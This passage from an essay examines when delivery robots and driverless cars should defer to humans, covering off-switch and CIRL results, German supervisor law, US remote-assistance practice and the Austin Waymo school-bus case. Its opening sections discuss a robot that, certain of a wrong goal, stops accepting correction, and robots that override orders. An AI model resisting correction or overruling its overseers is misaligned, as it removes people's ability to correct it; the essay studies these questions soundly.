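Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. This is useful for the medicine robot, which can see the queue, while the customer knows how bad the pain is. The robot can give the customer enough to decide by saying, "Eight people would have to move aside in the rain, and going around takes 20 minutes longer." Asking only "Shall I go through?" would leave out most of what it knows. But in some versions of the game, an assistant that can communicate only a little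 should defer less often than one that can't communicate at all.

Finally, the robot's beliefs may be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey's reply to the original result, starts from the likelihood that the first version of any advanced system will contain errors. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a goal that only the human knows. If a software error makes the robot certain of the wrong goal, it loses the uncertainty that gave it a reason to accept correction. MIRI, the institute that published the reply, says in its summary, *New paper*, that we should also look for systems that obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified module works.

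It seems clear that a delivery robot's stop button should work even if the robot's estimate of the customer's preferences is badly wrong. The robot can then use the rule for asking on ordinary questions, where a mistaken estimate delays somebody by 20 minutes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against making robots artificially unsure so that they ask more. A robot that overestimates its uncertainty becomes less useful, and the loss grows with the number of options it has.

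### Whether to obey the answer

When the customer answers, the robot may have reason to think the answer is a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that uses them to estimate what the human wants and acts on that estimate. It proves that the second robot does at least as well on average if its model of the human is correct. The best robot obeys every order only if the human never makes mistakes. For example, a car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

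These benefits depend on a correct model. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out some of the features that mattered to the human disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models contained extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than a blindly obedient one.

Suppose a customer has for weeks told the medicine robot to go through queues, but today says "go around" after seeing a neighbor on crutches in the camera picture. A robot that models only the delay and the number of people might treat this order as a slip, even though the customer is responding to something its model leaves out.

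Milli and colleagues propose a test for such gaps. The robot obeys a first batch of orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether it would have followed each one using a model fitted to that order alone. If the model has the right features, the robot almost always would have. If it often would not have, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

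In Milli's model, the robot and human want the same thing, and no one else is affected. On a pavement, a robot's actions can also affect pedestrians, so its obedience needs a limit. The robot can override an order to protect them, but it shouldn't overrule the customer's choice between two harmless routes just because it thinks the customer would prefer the other one.

### Adding a term for authority

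All these results assume that one option is better for the human and that the difficulty is finding out which. In a hard choice, neither option is better, so neither the robot nor the human can choose the worse one. That makes e_r and e_h both zero, and so the left side of the rule is zero. Any wait makes the right side greater than zero, so the robot should never ask.

That conclusion is too quick, because the customer's answer can do something other than correct a mistake. It can give permission for 20 more minutes of waiting. If having the right person decide is worth V, the rule becomes

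(1 − q)[(e_r − e_h)L + V] > ct + qF

In a hard choice this reduces to (1 − q)V > ct + qF. With the earlier numbers, V must be above about 7.1 points to justify a 30-second wait and about 19.4 to justify a 90-second one. Each second of obstruction subtracts 0.2 points, so a company that has its robots wait 30 seconds for an answer is treating letting the customer decide as worth at least 36 seconds of blocked pavement. For a 90-second wait, the figure is 97 seconds.

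No sensor can measure V, so somebody has to set it. Left to itself, the company will probably set it based on what calls cost and how much customers like being asked. Customers may want a high value because a waiting robot mostly obstructs other people. Whoever sets V should at least do it openly, and a city could limit the damage by capping how long a robot may stand in a narrow gap.

V should also depend on who answers. If the choice belongs to the customer, asking an operator who has no authority to make it adds nothing to V, although the operator may still know more than the robot. V is zero when the customer has already given an instruction that covers the case. V must never become a bonus for each question, or the robot could raise its score by asking unnecessary questions.

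The human may also reply that either route will do. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the off-switch game to humans who can't rank the options, perhaps because they have several utility functions in mind. In its framework, a person's choice can include both options. "Either" is a valid answer to the robot's call, because the customer has accepted both routes and the robot may now pick one at random.

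Another approach is to give deference strict priority. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces a system's single reward with five, for deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and success at the task. It ranks them, with deference first, so that no gain in a lower one can outweigh a loss in a higher one.

This is a sensible way to protect an off switch, but a robot that applied it to every choice of route could be left standing in the gap until someone answered. Scerri and colleagues found a more selective version useful. They let users forbid an assistant from acting alone in particular situations, because some users wanted a say in those whatever the calculation recommended. A delivery customer could do the same for deliveries that would arrive more than half an hour late, and leave the rest to the calculation.

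### When deferral makes sense

The extended rule implies four conditions for deferral. The robot needs enough time to get an answer before its options disappear. It needs a way to wait that does little harm, so that c stays low. The person who answers must know better than the robot, have the authority to decide, or sometimes both. The stakes, L or V, must be high enough to justify the wait.

The medicine robot has time to ask, since both routes will probably still be there in a minute. Whether the wait is harmless depends on when it calls. If it stops in the gap before calling, it is in people's way for the whole call. If it detects the queue from 40 meters away and calls while still moving at walking pace, it has about half a minute before it gets there. A 30-second call then doesn't inconvenience the people on the pavement, and V only has to exceed about 1 point instead of 7.1.

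The customer can accept a longer wait, the operator can see the queue, and the stakes are low. The robot should therefore call early if the customer usually answers quickly, and otherwise follow the company's rule or toss a coin. It should not keep redialing while it stands in the gap.

Deferral is much easier to justify for the car stuck behind a broken-down van. The car would have to cross a solid line to pass, and it may have no lawful way around. It has already stopped and can stay there for some time, though the drivers behind will grow impatient. A trained operator can check the oncoming lane if the cameras show enough of it. The passenger may see just as well but can't authorize the crossing. If the car may not cross without permission, it has to wait for permission or for the van to move, even if the wait is long. It would therefore be wrong to put a number on V and compare it with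 the delay.

In an imminent collision, the first two conditions fail. A car traveling at 50 kilometers an hour covers nearly 14 meters a second, so if a child runs out 28 meters ahead, there are about two seconds until impact. That isn't enough time for a remote human to understand the scene, let alone weigh the options. The car can't pause while it waits for an answer either, because braking and doing nothing are both among the options to be decided. The stakes are very high and the human might be a better judge, but neither helps if the answer arrives too late. Someone therefore has to build the values that govern the car's response into it beforehand.

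### Deferral in German law

Germany's Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, StVG) divides the work in a similar way. Since 2021 it has allowed driverless vehicles to operate in approved areas under a "technical supervisor", who must be a human and can deactivate the vehicle and approve driving maneuvers. Section 1e sets out what the vehicle must be able to do, and section 1f lists the supervisor's duties.

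For a car that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, as behind the van, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The vehicle brings itself to a safe stop, in the safest place it can reach.
2. It proposes one or more maneuvers for continuing the journey and sends the supervisor data for judging the situation.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal. The supervisor must release the maneuver if the vehicle has displayed it, the data are good enough to judge the situation, and the maneuver would not endanger road safety.
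4. The vehicle carries out the maneuver itself.

The Act defines permitted maneuvers by their trigger and by the supervisor's safety test, rather than listing them. Section 1e also covers other problems the vehicle can't handle alone. In those cases the vehicle must ask for help with enough time to spare, so German law doesn't require the supervisor's constant attention. The supervisor can then specify a maneuver instead of approving one. The vehicle must check that maneuver and, if it would endanger anyone, refuse it and make a safe stop.

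The supervisor has the authority to release a maneuver but little discretion. If the three conditions in step 3 hold, section 1f requires them to release it, even if they would personally rather wait. They have to judge whether the maneuver is safe, and that judgment can be right or wrong. This fits the original rule, with its error rates, better than Chang's idea of a person committing to one side of a hard choice.

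The Act also covers unanswered calls, requiring the vehicle to bring itself to a safe stop if the radio link fails. This default is cautious, but it places the burden F on whoever is behind the vehicle.

The vehicle has to settle conflicts at the moment of a crash without help from a supervisor. Section 1e requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the vehicle can't avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, the system must take their importance into account and put human life first. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. Parliament set these priorities in advance, and the maker has to build them in.

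The trigger in step 1 is practical because software can check whether a path crosses a solid line far more easily than it can recognize a hard choice. But it also limits the duty to ask to conflicts between progress and traffic law, which leaves out other conflicts of values. If a driverless taxi may lawfully stop at the passenger's door or 150 meters further on, the Act doesn't require it to ask anyone which she would prefer. A similar rule for pavements would let the medicine robot choose between the queue and the detour without a call, because both routes are legal.

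## What the remote person sees, decides and answers for

Germany's Road Traffic Act specifies when a technical supervisor must approve a maneuver. The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, so each company decides what its remote staff can see and do. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote assistance. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), compares their answers, though every company refused to disclose how often humans step in.

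### How a request runs

In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the help Aurora's driverless trucks get to the advice a dispatcher gives a human trucker. Waymo's head of operations, a former Navy pilot, rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers. Those dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, while Waymo's agents deal with a car only when it sends a request.

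In its letter to Markey, the robotaxi company Motional gives the clearest account of a single request. Its example is a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a busy pickup point.

1. The car makes a safe stop and contacts the remote center.
2. It sends an agent information about the scene and a plan for continuing.
3. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as changing lanes twice to get around the blockage.
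4. The car checks its surroundings again before it moves. If it detects something in its path, it stays where it is, whatever the agent suggested.
5. If the agent can't solve the problem, the car remains stopped, and Motional may send someone to it.

At Waymo, each request goes to an available agent with the right training, who typically spends a few seconds on it and then becomes available again. According to Waymo's letter, a car may ask for help even when it could confidently continue alone, and it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. Requests that the car resolves itself don't count as deferrals.

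What the remote person can see and hear varies between companies. Motional's agents get feeds from the outside cameras and sensors, but they can't see or hear inside the cabin. An agent helping to choose a drop-off point wouldn't know that the passenger has two heavy suitcases beside her. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, remote staff can see and hear what the car does and check what it intends to do next. Tesla's operators can talk to passengers who ask for help.

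Companies also ask their agents to do different things. A Waymo agent may just have to check whether a car is clean or empty, which requires only a clear view. May Mobility's agents suggest or approve choices that may take a car "outside of its pre-approved driving behavior", so they need the authority to permit those choices as well as a clear view.

### What the seven companies allow

The companies gave some of these figures in their letters and others in answers to follow-up questions from Markey's office. Latency is the delay before an event at the vehicle appears on the remote person's screen, or before a command reaches the vehicle. The figures are for one direction only.

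| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | Latency in milliseconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Michigan | 100–140, worst case 500 |
| Motional | Approve or suggest plans | Nevada | 300 to the agent, 80 to the car |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 |
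| Tesla | Advise, nudge the car, or drive it at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Give information or advice | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 from US centers, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess scenes and suggest paths | United States | Worst case 333 |

Tesla is the only company in this table whose operators can drive the car. They may take direct control as a last resort, when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets an operator move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it. That would help the people stuck behind a robotaxi that is blocking a junction. But latency matters more when the operator is driving, because a car at 10 mph travels about 1.3 meters in 300 milliseconds, and Tesla gave no figure for its latency.

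Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close. If a car stops in a fast lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph with the wheels at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, agents had used this tool only in training. Under the test that Shi and colleagues propose, this counts as assistance if the prompt passes through the car's own planning, but not if it goes more or less straight to the car's controls.

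Waymo argues that network quality matters more than distance, since its American centers are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office replies that latency is two-thirds higher for agents abroad, which it calls an unnecessary risk. But an extra tenth of a second makes little difference when an agent is answering a question. Waymo says a complete answer takes "a matter of seconds", including the time the agent spends looking and typing. If it takes five seconds, a child walking at an ordinary pace covers about 7 meters between the question and the answer, compared with 35 centimeters during a 250-millisecond transmission. The bigger danger is that the scene changes while the agent is thinking, so the car has to check the scene again before it moves.

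Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number of agents on duty worldwide at about 70 on February 17, when the company had 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles. About half the agents work in the Philippines, but the team that deals with collisions and emergency services is entirely in the United States.

The February ratio may be out of date, because Waymo's fleet has grown and the company doesn't appear to have published a newer count of agents. In November 2026, the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, describes these as nearly three-quarters of the fleet, which implies a total of about 3,900.

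### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side, were extended. It was daylight, and the road was dry. The street has two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central divider, so Texas law requires drivers going either way to stop for the bus.

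An empty Waymo car approaching the school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. According to the NTSB, three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

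Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the Waymo asked because other cars were passing. NTSB's own account gives no reason for the question. If the report is right, human drivers breaking the law led the car to ask about a decision it had already made correctly.

In the Austin case, the agent didn't need to weigh values to answer correctly. The signals were on, and the agent's answer was false. But the car used that answer to decide whether to drive past a place where children might be crossing, and it had asked the agent only to classify a bus. The agent had to remember what was at stake, which a question like "Should I drive past this bus while students are getting on?" would have made clear.

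The question also combined two things, so "no" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. The NTSB doesn't report which the agent meant, what the agent saw, or whether the screen offered an answer such as "can't tell". A flashing light can look dark in a single frame, so a frozen picture could have made someone think the lights were off, but it would hardly have hidden two extended stop arms.

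The car was correctly waiting before the answer arrived. Waiting longer would have done little harm, because a school bus usually leaves within a minute or two. The wrong "no" sent the car past boarding children, a far worse mistake than a wrong "yes", which would only have delayed an empty car.

Some invented numbers show how good an answer must be to justify driving on. Suppose that passing a bus with active signals is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly behind one without them. If p is the probability that the signals are active, the car should go only if

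1,000p < 1 − p

so p has to be below about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose the car starts out evenly split, and agents give the wrong answer once in 100 times. After hearing "No", the car should still think there is a 1 in 100 chance that the signals are active, which is ten times too high. If its cameras had made it 90 percent sure that they were active, the chance after a "No" would be about 1 in 12. In both cases the car should stay where it is.

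Neth distinguishes between learning from a person's answer and deferring to it. A car that learned from the agent's answer would have treated it as evidence and combined it with what its own cameras showed, while a car that deferred would simply have done as the answer implied. NTSB has not described how Waymo's software used the "No", but the car behaved as if it deferred.

A safer design would let one agent's answer make the car more cautious but not less. If the agent said "Yes, it's a school bus," the car would stay still. If the agent said "no," the question would go to a second agent unless the car's cameras also showed no school bus. This would sometimes leave a car waiting behind a parked bus with nobody on board. A company might reasonably accept such delays for school buses but not for empty bags in the road.

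### Why the car did not reject the answer

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this, and it asks whether the agent lacked a US driver's license or was looking at an outdated picture. The agent probably had a license, since the agents without one work in the Philippines and this one was in Michigan. An ordinary delay couldn't explain the mistake either, because the signals had been active since before the car asked, and a picture a quarter of a second old would have shown them.

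The kind of check the car makes may be more important. When an agent suggests a path, the car can avoid a collision by checking for people and objects in the way. In an example from Waymo's letter, a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. But an agent's answer about a bus's signals changes the car's model of the scene, which the car may then use to decide whether passing is safe. If the road ahead looked clear and the car accepted the answer that the bus wasn't loading, it had no remaining reason not to pass.

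Shi and colleagues would want the person to keep watching after giving advice like this, but Waymo returns agents to the pool within seconds, which leaves them little time to do so. If the Michigan agent had watched the car for another five seconds, they might have had time to notice the stop arms and correct the answer.

### A recall and a second inquiry

Two months earlier, Waymo had finished correcting a different error with school buses. Waymo told NHTSA in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software is designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. An August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. In some cars that had stopped for a school bus, the software then calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car set off again.

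This value conflict had an obvious answer. Keeping out of a bus's way is considerate, but staying stopped while children cross matters much more. Waymo changed the software so that it no longer prioritized keeping out of the way over staying stopped, and by November 17 all 3,067 affected vehicles had the new version. The company knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

The Austin car passed the bus eight weeks later. By then its maker had ranked the two values correctly, but the ranking only applies if the car correctly identifies a school bus with active signals. A sensible rule set in advance can still fail if somebody supplies the wrong fact.

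The NTSB's account was still preliminary in September 2026 and identified no probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear before 2027. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, roughly estimates that Waymo's record of school bus violations is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'.

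Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry on November 9 into whether the recall's software fix worked. Most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had fixed every car. Schools in Austin have recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. The inquiry will examine what caused the later incidents, which may show how many followed an agent's answer and how many the software caused by itself. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre, though that period includes the summer holidays.

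### A delivery robot at a police line

In September 2022, police taped off a street near Hollywood High School in Los Angeles after a report of a shooting, which turned out to be a hoax. A video shows a Serve Robotics delivery robot rolling up to the tape. A bystander lifts the tape, and the robot goes under it and continues through the scene. Serve Robotics said that a human operator had decided to cross.

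The operator could have decided correctly without a clearer view. Police tape means that nobody may pass without police permission, which neither a bystander nor a delivery company employee can give. If the operator took the lifted tape as an invitation, the mistake is understandable, because somebody at the scene seemed to be letting the robot through, and on a screen it may be hard to tell a police officer from a helpful stranger.

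The two cases call for different precautions. In Austin, a second person checking or a clearer picture might have been enough. In Hollywood, the company could have avoided the problem by requiring its robots to turn back at police tape unless an officer told them otherwise. The delivery would have been late, but the operator would have had no choice to make.

### What a remote person can know

A driver who reaches a stopped bus has usually been watching the road for several minutes, but a remote agent joins in the middle of the scene. The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. The Austin question covered only the first level, but to answer it well the agent had to notice the lights and stop arms, understand that the bus was loading, and anticipate that a child might step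 into the road.

Remote operation is difficult, according to a 2021 review by Mutzenich and colleagues, because operators don't feel the vehicle move and have to build a mental picture of its surroundings from what the equipment sends. As with other automated systems, they can also lose concentration during long quiet periods and need time to catch up when something happens. Waymo's pool system avoids some of the boredom, since agents don't have to watch a car that doesn't need help, but it also means that each request may come from a street they don't know.

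Most of what researchers know about latency comes from remote driving. In 2019, Neumeier and colleagues had 28 people drive in a simulator with various delays and found that they already drove worse at about 300 milliseconds. This is relevant to Tesla's 10 mph maneuvers, but much less so to an agent answering a question for a stationary car. Markey's office notes that no research has established how much latency makes remote assistance dangerous.

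Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found it in both experts and beginners, and concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it. The risk is clearest where the car sends a plan for approval, as Motional's cars do. An agent who sees a sensible-looking path may check whether it is possible without considering whether a different one would be better for the people waiting on the curb.

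The Austin case doesn't fit this pattern neatly. The car had stopped, which was a sign that the signals might be active, but the agent contradicted it. If the machine influenced the agent, it may have been because its question was so narrow. The agent could also have seen other cars driving past the bus and concluded that the bus wasn't loading, though the NTSB hasn't said so.

Working conditions can make it harder for agents to look carefully. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional tracks how long it takes to connect and resolve a request. Pressure to answer quickly gives agents a reason not to check the scene again, though speed does matter to people stuck behind a stopped car. Companies also differ in how long they expect agents to concentrate. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, including nights, while May Mobility gives its agents a 10-minute break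 for every 75 minutes worked.

A company could measure these effects by replaying recorded scenes to its agents, varying the wording of the question, and counting the mistakes. Waymo already trains agents on recordings of real events, so it could compare "Is this a school bus with active signals?" with "Is it safe and legal to pass this bus?" on the same clips. It could also include clips in which the car's proposed plan is wrong, to find out how often agents approve it.

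### Who is to blame

When a human driver passes a school bus illegally, the police know whom to fine. In Austin, the car did the driving, a remote agent gave the false answer, and engineers decided how the car would use it. Philosophers and social scientists have described several ways assigning blame can go wrong in such cases.

In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", where nobody is responsible for what the machines do. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. If a machine changes its behavior through learning, its maker may be unable to predict what it will do, and its operator may be unable to prevent it. It would be unfair to blame either of them and pointless to blame the machine.

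Matthias's argument fits the recall better than the January case. A new method of prediction made cars drive away from stopped school buses, which their engineers presumably neither wanted nor expected. But the responsibility gap was short. The first known event in Waymo's records was on September 22, 2025, and its engineers had identified the cause by the end of October. From then on, the company could foresee more violations if it left the cars as they were.

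In January, there was hardly any gap. Any company that employs people knows they sometimes give wrong answers, and Waymo scores its agents on correctness, so it has some idea of how often they are wrong. It could have foreseen that an agent would one day wrongly answer "No" when asked about a bus with its signals on, and decided in advance what the car should do then.

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complicated automated system goes wrong, the nearest human can be blamed despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology's reputation. She called this a **moral crumple zone**, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, investigators and the public focused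 heavily on the operators' errors.

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the safety driver, who was in the car and had been looking away from the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had a duty to watch the road, but Uber had also put one person alone in the car, with very little to do but pay attention for long periods.

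The Michigan agent is even more exposed, because the agent's wrong "No" is on record and came just before the car moved. Waymo's letter describes "instant decertification for mistakes", after which an agent must retrain before answering live requests again. This is a sensible response to careless work, but it won't fix a badly worded question or a car that relies too heavily on one answer.

However, Elish's idea shouldn't excuse the agent completely. If the picture clearly showed two extended stop arms, the agent failed at what the job required. If the picture was dark, frozen or badly framed, the agent is much less to blame. It would therefore be premature to judge the agent before the NTSB has finished investigating.

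Serve Robotics explained the Hollywood crossing by saying that a human made the decision. That may have been true, but the explanation left out the robot's software and what the company had told its operators to do at police tape.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, neither of which requires a person to operate it directly. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Tracing requires that we can trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

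While the Waymo was stopped, it satisfied the tracking condition, because its designers wanted it to stop when children might cross, and it did stop. After the remote person answered, the stop arms were still out and children might still have crossed, but the car drove on. Involving a person made the car less responsive to the reason that mattered most, so it was under less meaningful control than it had been a few seconds earlier.

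Tracing leads first to the agent, who presumably knew that the car would use the answer. But the agent may not have understood how much depended on it, or that the car wouldn't check it against its own cameras. The people who wrote the question and decided what would follow from a "No" were much better placed to understand this, as were the managers responsible for school bus safety. The recall report shows that Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved the software fix and its Safety Board decided on the recall. By January, both knew that Waymo's cars had trouble with school buses.

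In 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pickup and drop-off times until the company could be sure that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, Shepardson reports. The people who made that policy decision had time to think and knew of the earlier violations, so they bear more responsibility for the risk to Austin's students than someone in Michigan who had a few seconds to look at a bus.

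Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, thinks what matters is whether the car and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together. He is right to judge them as one system, although calling the assistants "remote drivers" blurs the useful distinction between advising a car and steering it. People in the road can't tell whether a car is moving because of its software or because an assistant misread a picture, and the company chose how the car and the assistant would work together. The company should therefore answer to the public for both, and deal with an assistant's carelessness as an employer.

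### Blame when neither answer was wrong

A hard choice changes what a remote operator can be blamed for. Suppose the operator tells the medicine robot to go through the queue at the scaffolding, and neither route was better. Nobody can fairly accuse the operator of picking the worse option, but people might still complain that the operator didn't look at the picture, ignored what the company had promised the customer, or lacked the authority to accept a delay on the customer's behalf. A woman who had to press herself against a wet pole can also ask the company why it let the robot go that way, and "our operator chose it" would be a poor answer.

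A company needs good records to answer such complaints fairly. Waymo logs every interaction between agents and cars, Aurora records its sessions, and May Mobility records its agents' screens. But once a session ends, May Mobility doesn't keep the raw data the car streamed to the agent, so it has to rely on the screen recordings and the vehicle's log. A useful record would include the picture the person saw, the exact question, the available answers and the time the person took. With only the question and answer from Austin, an investigator would know that somebody said "No" but couldn't tell whether a more careful person would have said "Yes".

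## What asking costs full autonomy

Laitinen and Sahlgren don't explain why phoning the user would restrict where people could use "fully autonomous" robots. They could mean that a robot that phones for a decision doesn't count as fully autonomous, that it can't do jobs that leave no time for a call, or that it needs so many people to answer its calls that removing the driver saves little.

### What "fully autonomous" means

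If "autonomous" just means self-directed, one call to a remote human hardly reduces a robot's autonomy. The medicine robot drives itself to the scaffolding, receives the instruction to go around, and drives itself the rest of the way. Laitinen and Sahlgren also deny that robots have personal autonomy "of the sort that should be respected", so the robot doesn't lose what a person would lose if someone else made their decisions.

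A robot that asks a human to decide can still qualify as Level 4, as long as it can reach a safe stop by itself. A car that stops in the middle of a junction to wait for a reply is a more doubtful case, because it is still in danger and in the way. SAE International also advises against the word "autonomous" and says a system that depends on outsiders for important functions is better called "cooperative".

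Companies use the term "fully autonomous" more freely. In January 2022, Robotics 24/7's *Serve Robotics Launches Level 4 Autonomous Robots for Sidewalk Deliveries* repeated Serve's description of its robots as fully autonomous. According to Sherwood News, Serve has also estimated that the robots can handle over 80 percent of their environment by themselves, and said that they "raise their hand" when they need a supervisor's opinion. Both descriptions can be true if the robots can always stop safely, but few people who read "fully autonomous" would guess that a supervisor might have to help with the rest of the environment. Coco, a rival company, has had people drive its robots remotely with Xbox controllers.

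Asking for help disqualifies a robot from full autonomy only if "full" means never asking anyone anything. A taxi driver who phones a dispatcher about a closed road would not be fully autonomous by that definition either. It would be more useful for companies to tell people what their robots do when they ask for help and nobody answers.

### Choices that are too fast to defer

Human response time limits deferral much more than network delay does. This table shows how far a vehicle travels at a constant speed during a 300-millisecond network round trip, a five-second answer and a 40-second answer.

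| Vehicle | Speed | 300 milliseconds | 5 seconds | 40 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery robot | 3 mph (1.3 m/s) | 0.4 m | 7 m | 54 m |
| Car in a city | 35 mph (15.6 m/s) | 5 m | 78 m | 626 m |
| Car on a freeway | 65 mph (29.1 m/s) | 9 m | 145 m | 1,162 m |

The city car can still ask if it detects the problem early enough. It needs about 41 meters to stop gently from 35 mph (braking at 3 meters per second squared). If it detects a blocked lane 120 meters ahead, it can send a question, drive on for five seconds and still stop gently if it gets no answer. If it first detects the blockage at 60 meters, it has to start slowing down while it waits.

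Some choices leave too little time to ask a remote human, even when no collision is imminent. Suppose the traffic light turns amber when the car is 35 meters away and a van is following closely. Braking hard risks being hit by the van, and driving on risks entering the junction on red. An amber light at this speed usually lasts between three and four seconds, so an answer that takes five seconds would come too late, even over a perfect connection.

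Waiting for an answer is even harder on freeways, because a car that stops in a lane endangers everyone behind it. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after its cars entered work zones, and that Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets. Unexpected roadworks are a clear reason to stop and ask on a city street, but a car traveling at 65 mph has far fewer safe places to stop.

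A robot that relies on calls also needs a connection. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars typically pull over if they can't reach a remote assistant in time. The senator's staff take this as proof that the cars depend on timely human help. That seems right for difficult situations, though not for ordinary driving. The need for a connection would matter a lot for a delivery robot in a basement or an elevator.

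A robot that can call for help can do everything it could do without a phone, and can also get past some obstacles that would otherwise end its trip. Its range of tasks shrinks only if it has a duty to call. If Laitinen and Sahlgren are right that only a live human decision can settle a hard choice, no driverless car should go anywhere that a hard choice might arise within seconds, which rules out most roads. But if an earlier instruction from someone with the right authority is enough, the car can follow that instruction at the amber light and call only about the broken-down van.

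### How many people it takes to answer

Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots, each robot asks for help three times an hour, and an operator spends 40 seconds on each request. The robots send 3,000 requests an hour, which take 120,000 seconds to answer. At 3,600 seconds per operator per hour, the company needs 33.3 operators working without a pause between requests.

It needs more than that in practice, because requests don't arrive evenly. Engineers use the Erlang C formula, which a Danish engineer worked out for telephone exchanges about a century ago, to calculate the chance that a caller has to wait. With a workload of *a* fully occupied operators and *c* operators on duty, let

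T = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

The chance of waiting is then T / (S + T), and requests that have to wait do so for an average of 40 / (c − a) seconds. For the company's 1,000 robots, *a* is 33.3.

| Operators on duty | Time each is busy | Chance of waiting | Average wait for those who wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34 | 98% | 87% | 60 seconds |
| 36 | 93% | 55% | 15 seconds |
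| 40 | 83% | 19% | 6 seconds |
| 45 | 74% | 4% | 3 seconds |

Forty looks sensible because about four in five requests reach an operator immediately, and the rest usually wait only a few seconds. Each robot still spends two minutes an hour stopped while operators handle its requests.

A fleet of 1,000 robots with one operator for every 25 needs 40 operators on duty around the clock. That takes 168 people working 40 hours a week, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave, so the company employs about one operator for every six robots.

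Waits are worse at small companies. A company with 100 robots and four operators has the same number of robots per operator, but two-thirds of its requests have to wait, for a minute on average, because a few simultaneous calls can occupy all four operators.

The formula also assumes that requests arrive independently, which isn't true during a power cut. If the traffic lights go out and every robot asks at each crossing, demand might triple to 9,000 requests an hour. Forty operators can answer only 3,600, so the backlog would grow by 90 requests a minute.

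The queue doesn't grow at that rate for long, because a robot waiting for an answer sends no new questions. Together, the operators complete one request a second. A moving robot now asks once every 400 seconds, so 400 moving robots are enough to keep all the operators busy. The other 600 end up standing still, each for about ten minutes per question. About 470 of them have stopped within the first ten minutes.

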